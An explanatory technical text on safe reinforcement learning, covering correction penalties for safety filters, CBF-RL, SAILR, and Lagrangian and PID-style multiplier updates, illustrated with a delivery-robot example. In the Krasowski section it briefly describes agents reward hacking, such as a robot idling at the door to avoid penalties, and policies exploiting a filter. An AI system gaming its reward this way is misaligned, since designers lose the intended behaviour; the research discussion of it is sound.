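The size of the charge determines how fast the robot learns. Suppose the robot chooses only between the shortcut and the long way, is equally likely to pick either at first, and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1.

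| Charge per correction | Reward for proposing the shortcut | Updates until the robot proposes it on 1% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Never |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | About 5,400 |
| 1 | 5 | About 540 |
| 4 | 2 | About 134 |

If the filter leaves safe proposals alone, any positive penalty for corrections is in principle enough to ensure that an optimal policy never triggers one. The agent can get the same result without the penalty by proposing the safe action that the filter would have substituted. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument too, but add that in practice nothing guarantees that the trained policy will always be safe.

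### The shape of the charge

The simplest penalty is a constant for every correction. It works for the robot's three separate choices but gives little guidance when actions are continuous. If a filter caps the robot's speed at 2 meters per second, proposals of 2.1 and 5 receive the same penalty, so a policy that follows the critic's slope isn't pushed to slow down.

A common alternative is to penalize the squared gap between the proposed and executed actions. With α = 1, the penalty is 1 for a proposal of 3 and 9 for a proposal of 5, so slowing down toward the limit always reduces it. Markgraf and colleagues show that this penalty restores the slope that the filter removed. They also cite an earlier experiment in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant ones.

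The squared penalty is weak near the limit, where exceeding the cap by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01. Suppose the robot's reward equals its actual speed, and exploration noise gives its proposed speeds a standard deviation of 0.2 meters per second. The best average proposal then depends on α.

| α | Best average proposal | Share of proposals above the cap | Average speed, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
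| 1 | 2.11 | 71% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 29% | 1.85 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 6% | 1.68 |

With the lightest charge, the robot does best by aiming above the cap and letting the filter trim the excess. If an engineer removed both the filter and the noise, the robot would drive at 2.11 all the time. The heaviest charge keeps the robot under the cap but makes it about 15% slower than the lightest charge does. These results are consistent with the argument that any positive charge is enough, because that argument assumes the policy can stop exploring and aim exactly at the limit.

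### How much to charge a drone

The drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the squared gap as the penalty and tested four weights, with five training runs for each. Without the filter, agents trained with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 scored 11, 31, 211 and 202 out of 250, respectively. Scores varied more at a weight of 10 than at 100, with standard deviations of 50 and 19, so some of the flights at a weight of 10 probably went badly.

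With the filter on, the best weight was 1, which gave a score of 214. A developer who tuned the weight under normal operating conditions would therefore pick an agent that can hardly fly without the filter. The developer couldn't tell this from the filtered scores, which differ by only 12 points across the four weights.

The reward only slightly favored breaking the limit. The best agent trained and flown without a filter scored 229, 15 points more than the best filtered agent.

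The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie drone, but they kept the filter on, so those flights don't show what the policy would do alone. The training figures are a little more informative because the simulation included noise and random variations that let some violations past the filter. The share of training steps with a violation fell from 11.9% at a correction-penalty weight of 0.1 to 2.7% at a weight of 10. A policy that stays further from the limit would produce this pattern, although the results varied a lot between runs. The researchers advise against removing the filter even after training with this penalty.

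### CBF-RL: a filter plus a barrier-based reward

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL specifically so that the filter could come off. It uses a control barrier function, written h(q), which is positive when the robot's position q is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot among obstacles, h can be the distance to the nearest one. The filter requires the robot's velocity v to satisfy

∇h(q) · v ≥ −k h(q)

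where ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest and k is a positive constant. As in the multi-robot experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues, the permitted approach speed falls as the robot gets closer. With k = 2 per second, it may approach at 2 meters per second from 1 meter away and at 1 meter per second from half a meter away.

With a single constraint of this kind, a direct formula gives the nearest permitted velocity. Writing a for ∇h(q) and b for −k h(q),

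v_safe = v, if a · v ≥ b

v_safe = v + (b − a · v) a / ‖a‖², otherwise

The second line removes just enough of the velocity toward the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged. The rule assumes continuous time, but a simulator advances in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error disappears as the steps get shorter.

During training, the filter executes v_safe and the policy receives an extra reward term, which is never positive:

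r_cbf = min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

The first part grows in proportion to how far the proposal breaks the barrier rule, so unlike the squared penalty, it keeps its full slope up to the limit. The rest penalizes the gap between the proposed and executed velocities, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the robot is 1 meter from an obstacle and proposes to approach it at 3 meters per second. The filter cuts this to 2. With σ = 0.5, as in the paper's navigation experiment, the two parts are −1 and −0.98. That experiment multiplied the term by 100, so the penalty would be about 198. Exceeding the limit by even 0.1 meters per second would bring a penalty of about 14. The reward for moving toward the goal was at most 20 per step, and the penalty for hitting an obstacle was only 1.

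In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a flat, walled world with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained one policy with both the filter and the penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Reached the goal, filter on | Reached the goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|
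| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter are indistinguishable while it is on. When it is removed, the one that was not penalized for corrections does worse than a policy trained with no safety measures.

The penalty seems to account for nearly all the improvement. Adding the filter raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 environments. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training. The policy trained with both the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of environments when run without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty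 alone can't do.

These figures are success rates, so they don't count violations. A robot that breaks the barrier rule by approaching an obstacle too fast still counts as a success if it misses the obstacle, while one that runs out of time presumably counts as a failure even if it never hit anything.

The control trained with neither measure is also weak. Its only explicit incentive to avoid obstacles was a penalty of 1 for hitting one, while the barrier term could subtract hundreds of points. A control with a much larger collision penalty would show whether the agent learns more from penalizing corrections than from penalizing collisions.

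Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. In one test, the robot slowed and steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. In another, it climbed stairs without seeing them. To keep the robot from catching its toes, the barrier for the stairs measured the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The policy climbed steps 0.3 meters high, while a policy trained without the barrier method clipped its feet on them and stumbled.

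The robot tests show that an unfiltered policy can work on hardware with noisy sensors. But the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate, and it doesn't test a filter-only or penalty-only policy on the robot, so the tests add little to the comparison in simulation.

### What to record after a correction

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a correction, one of which is to penalize the proposed action. They compared all four on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in place, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

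Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, whether the filter substituted a random safe action or the nearest one. The reward was also higher than the unfiltered agents' average. Recording the executed action helped only when the filter chose the nearest safe action, whether or not a second record penalized the proposed action. A random substitute is often an action the policy would rarely choose, which is a particular problem for on-policy methods such as PPO.

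Counting corrections doesn't test how the agent would behave with the filter removed, because the filter keeps returning the quadrotor to familiar states. Hovering is also an easy case, because the best position is well inside the safe region, so the agent has no incentive to leave it.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks the penalty could fail altogether through reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend, or through goal misgeneralization, where it learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, if the delivery robot is clumsy and triggers three corrections on every long trip, a penalty of 3 per correction reduces the trip's reward to 6 − 9 = −3. The robot can then do better by waiting at the door, where it triggers no corrections but also delivers nothing.

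Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison that did include removal tests. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, they trained 880 agents on a pendulum and two versions of a spacecraft docking task. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter, which they call "run time assurance", and 100 times without it. The table gives the success rates of PPO agents trained with one of the four filter designs.

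| Task | Charge for corrections | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, removing the filter lowered the success rate by 58 points for agents trained without a penalty for corrections and by 27 points for agents trained with one. But the penalty also lowered the success rate with the filter on. In three dimensions, the penalized agents docked as well without the filter as with it. The unpenalized agents docked poorly in both cases, so their small drop doesn't mean they had learned the limit.

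Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, and that this happens less often when corrections are penalized. Agents with identical settings differed depending on their random seed. The penalty in the docking tasks was very small. Each corrected step reduced the reward by 0.001, while a successful docking added 1, so an agent corrected at all 1,000 steps of an episode would lose only 1 point. The researchers left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

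Policies trained with a filter that had a precomputed safe region and intervened only at the last moment performed best once the filter was removed. Policies trained with filters that continually steered the agent away from the boundary did less well, possibly because the agent's experience was less varied.

Training with no filter and penalizing actual violations was the most reliable method overall. Penalizing the agent for corrections came second, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend it when violations during training are unacceptable.

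### Ending the episode at each intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that penalizes corrections much more harshly and comes with a mathematical guarantee about the policy after the backup is removed. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes something too risky. The learning algorithm's data leave out what the backup policy does and record the episode as ending there with a reward of −1.

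The agent usually loses more from the episode ending than from the −1. Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery per step, rewards are scaled so that each delivery by the long way earns 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the episode ends, the robot loses future deliveries worth about 60.

To decide when to intervene, SAILR estimates how much more likely the agent is to end up in an unsafe state if it takes the proposed action instead of the backup policy's. It intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. For small η and σ, the trained policy running with no intervention satisfies

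probability of failure ≤ B + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

B is the estimated probability of failure if the backup policy runs from the start, and σ allows for errors in the estimates. ε is how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible in the altered problem. The failure probability is discounted, so earlier failures count more.

The bound is useful only if these terms are very small. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted probability of failure. Rewards in the theorem range from 0 to 1 per step, so a long episode can earn up to 100, and a policy only 1 point short of the best makes the bound meaningless. A larger penalty helps because the last term is really ε divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of −100, a shortfall of 1 would add only 0.01. The bound on lost reward would roughly double, unless the best safe policy never triggers an intervention,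 in which case it would stay at ε.

The guarantee also requires that the filter always allow the agent at least one action. Suppose a fast lane earns 1 per step for five steps and then leads to a state where the filter blocks every action. Taking the lane earns 5 − 1 = 4 after the penalty for the correction. If the safe route earns only 3, the agent learns to take the lane and rely on the backup policy at the end, and it would crash without that backup. A larger penalty would fix this case, but for any fixed penalty, a long enough lane brings the problem back.

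Wagener and colleagues think something like this happened in one of their experiments. A simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the filter predicted the height only one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, yet the policy was consistently unsafe when it ran without the filter. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without intervention.

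The other experiment is closer to the delivery robot's situation. A simulated robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed, but part of the circle lay outside the permitted region. Running without intervention, SAILR's policies did better on both reward and safety than agents trained with CPO or with learned multipliers. This is fairly good evidence that a policy can keep to a limit unaided even when breaking it would earn more reward. But the experiment didn't include agents trained with the same filter and no penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

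### Correcting the policy without a charge

Cao and Borrelli train for performance and safety in separate steps, so there is no penalty weight α to tune. They alternate between steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that pull the network's outputs toward the filter's corrected actions. The designer still has to decide how many safety steps to take. Their method copies demonstrations instead of learning from reward, so only the demonstrations can push the network to break the limit.

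*FAITH* and the method of Oh and colleagues need no charge either, but only because their filters stay on.

### Avoiding the filter or avoiding the harm

Penalizing corrections teaches the policy where the filter intervenes. If the filter keeps the robot out of the yard at all hours, the robot learns to stay out even at midnight, when nobody is there. If the filter's model leaves out forklifts on the long way, the robot gets no penalty for driving into their path. The humanoid's stair barrier has the same limitation, since it guards against hitting the next riser but not against slipping off the step.

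Designers usually choose the penalty to make training work, so it may not reflect the size of the danger either. The Snake researchers suspected that the agent learned so little from their penalty partly because it was the same for a slight risk as for near-certain death.

For the delivery robot, a charge that works with the filter in place can be too small without it. With the filter, a charge of 1 is enough to make the robot prefer the long way, because the two routes would otherwise earn the same. Without the filter, the shortcut earns 10 and the long way 6, so the charge would have to exceed 4 to keep the robot out of the yard. A robot trained with a charge of 1 passes a removal test as long as its policy stays frozen. If it continues to learn without the filter, the shortcut earns 9 even after the charge, and any exploration will eventually teach the robot to take it.

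A perfect filter makes this hard to avoid, because the corrections are the policy's only evidence of what is dangerous. Agents penalized for real violations learn from the harm itself, which may be why they performed best in Hamilton and colleagues' comparison.

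## Lagrangian penalties: how the price is learned and what it leaves in the policy

Hamilton and colleagues got their most reliable unfiltered agents by penalizing real violations, but someone had to choose the penalty's size. The delivery robot needs a penalty above 4 to stay out of the yard, but a designer can't work that out without knowing the rewards in advance. With a Lagrangian method, the designer instead specifies how many violations are acceptable, and training finds the penalty.

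### Turning a budget into a price

As before, the Lagrangian combines expected reward with expected cost and the budget d:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d )

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ ≥ 0 that makes L smallest. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the highest-reward policy within the budget.

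Training reverses the order. It looks for the policy that maximizes L at the current λ, then moves λ in the direction that lowers that maximum. When λ increases by a small amount, L changes by −(J_c − d) times that amount, so the update is

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( J_c(π) − d ) )

where η is a step size and the maximum keeps the price from going negative. An example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, has a cost limit of 25, an initial λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Under this rule, an average episode cost of 50 would raise λ to 0.876 in one update.

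*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) traces the Lagrangian approach to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. It also notes the practical difficulty of having to train at three speeds, with the critic learning fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

### The robot's price

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of d = 0.25, or one crossing for every four deliveries. If it takes the shortcut with probability p and the long way otherwise, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within budget is therefore p = 0.25, which earns an average reward of 7.

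With a penalty of λ, the shortcut is worth 10 − λ and the long way is worth 6, so the two routes are worth the same to the robot when λ = 4.

| λ | Best choice at this price | Highest L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortcut | 10 |
| 2 | Shortcut | 8.5 |
| 4 | Shortcut, long way or any mixture | 7 |
| 6 | Long way | 7.5 |

The lowest number in the right-hand column is 7, which is also the best reward available within the budget. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that these two values always match if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside the budget. This holds even though the problem lacks the convexity that usually guarantees a match.

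The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, a third has exactly the average of their rewards and the average of their costs, so the best achievable reward, plotted against the budget, can't curve upward. The price is the slope of that plot, meaning the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow. For the robot, the plot is the line 6 + 4d, so the price is 4.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, so the match is only approximate for them. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error. They add that commonly used networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, which isn't as flexible as the result requires.

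They also tested the method in a small grid world where the shortest route to a goal crossed an unsafe bridge. The constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability, and the agent learned to take the longer route over a safe bridge.

The theorem guarantees that the right λ gives the right value of L, but not that training with that λ will find the right policy. At λ = 4, a robot that always crosses, one that never crosses and one that crosses on a quarter of its deliveries all have an L of 7, but only the last is the solution.

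A deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice in the same state, can't be that solution, because it crosses the yard either every time or never. At any fixed price, the learner faces an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy, so it doesn't need to randomize. The budget makes randomizing necessary, but the learner never optimizes against it directly.

### What reaches the policy

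The budget is a constant in L, so it disappears when training computes how L changes with the policy. A policy-gradient method with separate critics for reward and cost works from the blended advantage

A = ( A_r − λ A_c ) / ( 1 + λ )

where A_r is the usual advantage, for reward, and A_c is its counterpart for cost. The division keeps the updates from growing too large when λ is high. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use this scaling, and so does SafePO.

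For a robot that already crosses on a quarter of its deliveries and takes the long way on the rest, the advantages before the division are:

| Choice | A_r | A_c | Blend at λ = 3 | Blend at λ = 4 | Blend at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Long way | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wait | −7 | −0.25 | −6.25 | −6 | −5.75 |

At a penalty of 3, the update pushes the robot toward the shortcut, and at 5 it pushes the robot away. At 4, the update doesn't push the robot in either direction, so nothing keeps its crossing rate at 25%.

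The policy's update would be the same if the designer had dropped the constraint and set the shortcut's reward to 6. Paternain and colleagues make this point about fixed weights, which amount to designing a single reward that covers every objective. So a robot trained at a price of 4 only has to learn that the shortcut is about as good as the long way, not that it is highly rewarded but forbidden.

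Other parts of the training system may keep reward and cost separate. In reward-constrained policy optimization, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, a single critic learns the value of the blended reward. Stooke and colleagues instead train separate critics for reward and cost, because λ can change quickly and a critic of the blend would go out of date. The cost critic estimates how dangerous each situation is, but the policy can run without it. In the standard form, the deployed policy takes neither λ nor d as an input.

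Unlike the masked robot, the robot trained with a penalty has crossed the yard many times, so its crossing rate reflects both the reward and the penalties it received there.

### The last policy and the average policy

Suppose λ starts at 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, and the robot always settles on the best choice for the current λ before λ changes. At first the shortcut is better, so the robot takes it on every delivery. This puts its cost 0.75 over budget, so each round adds 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to λ.

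After 54 rounds, λ reaches 4.06, and the robot switches to the long way. This puts it 0.25 under budget, so λ falls by 0.025 a round, to 4.035, then 4.01, then 3.985. At 3.985 the shortcut again has the higher penalized return, so the robot takes it for one round. λ then rises back to 4.06, and the cycle repeats forever.

Over each cycle of four rounds, the robot crosses in one round and takes the long way in three. Its average cost is 0.25 and its average reward is 7, as the designer wanted, but no single policy in the cycle achieves these averages. If training stops at a random point in the cycle, the designer has a three-in-four chance of getting a robot that never crosses and a one-in-four chance of getting one that always crosses. The same training method could therefore look perfect or useless in a test of the frozen policy, depending on when training stopped.

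In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show that this problem also arises outside toy examples with one decision. Their agent moves between a hub and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. When both regions' multipliers are below 1, however, the agent's best policy is to leave a region as soon as it arrives. If one region's multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best policy is to stay in that region permanently. When both multipliers equal 1, every policy is equally good, so the multipliers don't help find the right one.

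The same paper proves that behavior over the whole run meets the constraints in the long-run average, and that its average reward is within a small distance of the best possible (at most 0.03 for the robot with a step size of 0.1). The guarantee requires the price updates to continue, and it doesn't apply to the policy at any particular step.

The price λ also records past excess cost. As long as it never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size η times the total cost so far in excess of the budget. A robot whose price has climbed to 4 with a step size of 0.1 has accumulated an excess of about 40, when one round of constant crossing adds 0.75. The later cycle uses exactly the budget, so it never offsets this excess. The effect on the average shrinks over time, and the average is down to 0.254 after 10,000 rounds, but the crossings still happened. A step size of 0.01 would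 have allowed ten times as many.

In real training, the price changes before the policy has settled. If the robot takes one small gradient step for each price step, its crossing rate changes gradually. With exact gradients and very small steps, the crossing rate and the price circle around 25% and 4 without getting any closer. The price rises while the crossing rate is above 25%, so it peaks only when the rate has come back down to 25%. The price is then well above 4, so the rate keeps falling. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag between cost and price when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

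The policy can lag well behind the price. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the price passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The price kept rising in the meantime, which made the next overshoot larger.

An entropy bonus can stop the circling by making a mixture better than either pure choice. With a bonus weight of 1, a robot that chooses only between the shortcut and the long way can settle at a 25% crossing rate and a price of about 5.1, so the last policy is a good one. It is unclear how far this carries over to large networks, where the mixture has to be right in many states at once.

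Another remedy is to save policies throughout training and pick one at random whenever the agent starts a task. For the robot, the four policies from one cycle would be enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks, since it requires storing a long sequence of networks, and averaging their weights doesn't average their behavior.

One proposal is to give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ after deployment. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs met every requirement. This enforces the requirements, but the policy hasn't internalized them. It changes its behavior in response to a running tally, kept outside the network, of how far the agent has fallen short, and without that tally the requirements would no longer be enforced.

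### A budget is an allowance

When violations increase reward, the best policy violates the constraint as often as the budget allows. A robot that crossed on 10% of its deliveries would earn an average reward of 6.4, so by the designer's criterion it would be worse than the robot that crosses on 25% and earns 7. A policy that had learned exactly what the designer asked for would therefore fail a removal test that counted violations.

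Benchmark results show the same pattern. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate agents for two cost limits, with ten random seeds for each. In the four navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box. These are the averages under the standard price update:

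| Task | Cost, limit 10 | Reward, limit 10 | Cost, limit 25 | Reward, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 42.4 | 19.9 | 41.8 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 0.5 | 26.7 | 5.6 |
| Push | 8.9 | 0.6 | 25.4 | 4.4 |

When the limit rose from 10 to 25, cost more than doubled in every task. In three of them, the extra violations brought much more reward.

In the circle task, the extra cost brought no extra reward. An agent trained for the same limit with a well-chosen fixed price got a reward of 45.2 at a cost of only 4.8. The price update may be responsible, because it lowers the price whenever cost is under budget, even if cost could stay there with almost no loss of reward. Training then puts little pressure on the policy to avoid violations, even when they add little reward. Rewards varied a lot between seeds at the higher limit, so the apparent loss of reward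 may be noise, but the gap in cost is large.

These averages cover the last 5% of training, when the policy was still changing, so the final policy might have a different cost.

Single runs can also go over budget, since the budget limits only the average. Over 20 deliveries, the robot's budget allows five crossings on average, but the chance of six or more is 38%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that even a run that stays within its total budget can break the safety rule at particular steps.

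With a budget of zero, the robot's best policy is deterministic and any price above 4 will produce it, so the difficulty with mixtures disappears. But cost can't fall below zero, so the price can never come down. A softmax policy always keeps some small chance of crossing, and each crossing pushes the price up further. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

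### Making the price respond faster

The step size is hard to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another software library, warns that a high initial λ or step size can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to violations. The right values also depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplied all the robot's rewards by 10, λ would have to reach 40, and at the same step size the robot would spend ten times as long over budget.

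Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The standard update adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller also responds to the present excess (the proportional part) and to its rate of change (the derivative part):

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D )

Here Δ is the current excess J_c − d, I is the running total of excesses, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The three constants K weight these terms. If K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the standard method.

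The proportional part helps because it fades as soon as cost returns to budget. When a robot's policy and price circle close to the solution during training, with step sizes of 0.1 for both, one full circle takes about 240 updates. Adding a proportional part with K_P = 1 shrinks each swing to less than half the size of the one before.

In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, proportional control removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of settings, with little loss of reward. Raising the integral constant alone also stopped the oscillation, but the Lagrange multiplier then swung between extremes and the agents earned less reward. Across four tasks, proportional control reduced the total excess cost during training unless the integral constant was already very high. Derivative control could slow a rising cost before it reached the limit, which the standard method can't do.

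Later tests are less favorable. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update, a PID update and the best fixed Lagrange multiplier, and no method won consistently. In the navigation tasks, 11 of the 24 average costs were over the limit. The PID agents did worst in the goal task with a limit of 10, where their average cost was 27.5. But the experiment set K_P to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1. Cost scales may differ between the two setups, but such a small constant probably gave the proportional term little effect, so the comparison is a weak test of well-tuned PID control.

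*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses a more elaborate controller. It groups everything that disturbs the cost, including random noise and the policy's own learning, into a single unknown disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent changes in cost and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to compensate. The method also replaces the fixed budget d with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to d, so the multiplier doesn't react sharply to the large excess at the start of training.

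The paper reports that agents violated the limit up to 74% less often during training, that violations were up to 89% smaller, and that average cost fell by up to 67%. Typical gains were smaller. The table gives violation rates in two simulated driving tasks for the on-policy methods PPO and TRPO and the off-policy methods TD3 and DDPG.

| Learning algorithm and task | Standard update | PID | Disturbance-rejecting update |
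|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, reaching goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| DDPG, reaching goals | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The gliding target seems to matter at least as much as the estimator. In a test with PPO on the goal task, removing the target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, while removing the estimator's adjustable gain raised it to 54%.

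Most of these figures measure safety during training, not what the finished policy has learned. For final performance on a simulated swimmer, the paper reports a violation rate of 14% for PPO with the new update, down from 28% with PID control, and 12% for TRPO, down from 38%. A steadier multiplier therefore seems to produce a better policy, perhaps because training is less likely to end in the middle of a swing. The policy still learns from the same blended signal, though.

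### A separate price for each state

A single penalty also lets the policy take its risks where they gain the most reward. Suppose the robot works at two depots equally often. The shortcut earns 10 at the first depot, as before, and 8 at the second, while the long way earns 6 at both. With one overall budget of 0.25 crossings per delivery, the best policy crosses on half of its deliveries at the first depot and never crosses at the second. Pedestrians at the first depot face twice the average risk because the shortcut there earns more.

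If each depot had its own limit of 0.25, the robot would need a multiplier of 4 at the first and 2 at the second. With thousands of states, or a continuous range of them, no designer could list the multipliers, so researchers train a second neural network to output the multiplier for each state.

Such networks are even less stable than a single price. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, raising the price at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, because the network generalizes. Later, as the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the network gets less data from there, and the price it assigns there can drop when it should stay high.

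Their method, called ALaM, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess, which acts immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. It also computes a target price for each state,

λ_target(x) = max( 0, λ(x) + ρ F(x) )

and trains the network to match it. F(x) is the expected future cost from state x, and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. In eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods tested, and its training curves oscillated less than those of an earlier multiplier network.

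The paper also proves convergence, but the proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one. Reinforcement-learning problems don't generally meet that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence. They relaxed the limit on expected future cost from 0 to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) formulates a multiplier that depends on both the state and the action. The constraint is on how quickly the probability of remaining safe decays over time, so it targets the chance of failure more directly than a cost budget does.

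A multiplier network can encode detailed information about danger. The ALaM paper maps the network's output around obstacles and finds that the area with high multipliers expands as the robot's speed increases, consistent with its longer braking distance. The paper suggests using the network to monitor safety. But the policy receives this information only as a penalty during training, so an engineer who deploys the policy alone won't have the network's map of risk.

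## When the price, the budget or the reward changes

A robot trained with a penalty of 4 has learned that the shortcut through the yard is about as good as the long way, not that the yard is off limits. Such a policy may violate the limit as soon as the penalty falls or the forbidden action earns more reward.

A change in the price or the budget can affect a policy through further training or through the policy's inputs. If training continues, a new price alters the policy's weights. If the policy takes the price or the budget as an input, a new value alters its behavior without further training. If the policy is frozen and receives neither as an input, a change in the price can't affect it.

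### Training continues at a new price

Suppose the delivery robot crosses the yard on 25% of its deliveries at a price of 4. The designer then fixes the price at a new value, or the shortcut's reward changes, and training continues with the exact gradient and a step size of 0.1. This example still leaves out waiting.

| Change | Shortcut's value after the price | Long way's value | Where training leads | Updates to get within 1% of that |
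|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls to 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 | Always crosses | About 5,650 |
| Price rises to 4.1 | 5.9 | 6 | Never crosses | About 5,170 |
| Shortcut's reward rises to 15, price stays at 4 | 11 | 6 | Always crosses | About 113 |

Lowering the price by 0.1 is enough to make the robot eventually cross every time, and raising it by 0.1 is enough to make it never cross. The change is slow because the two routes differ by so little. After 100 updates, the crossing rate has moved from 25% to only about 33% at the lower price, or 19% at the higher one. The jump in reward does the same damage about 50 times faster.

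The worry is justified if the multiplier is fixed, but a Lagrangian method normally keeps adjusting it. After the reward rises to 15, the robot goes over budget and the multiplier climbs. At a multiplier of 9, the two routes are equally good again, and the robot returns to crossing on a quarter of its deliveries, on average over the cycle of policies described earlier.

Under the same assumptions as in that cycle, the multiplier takes about 67 rounds to rise from 4 to 9. If a round covers 100 deliveries, that is about 5,000 crossings over budget. Stooke and colleagues introduced a way to make the multiplier insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, which should shorten the rise when rewards grow.

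The price can also fall to zero while the reward for crossing is temporarily low. Suppose roadworks cut the shortcut's reward to 4. The robot takes the long way every time, which keeps it under budget and lowers the price until it reaches zero after 160 rounds. When the roadworks end and the reward returns to 10, no penalty discourages crossing, so the robot crosses on every delivery for the next 54 rounds.

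A change of budget is much easier to adapt to. If the designer cuts the budget from 0.25 to 0.1, the multiplier can stay at 4, because each extra crossing still gains 4. Only the proportion of rounds spent crossing has to change.

For a fixed policy, the Lagrange multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its maximum permitted value as soon as cost exceeds the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier varies continuously with cost.

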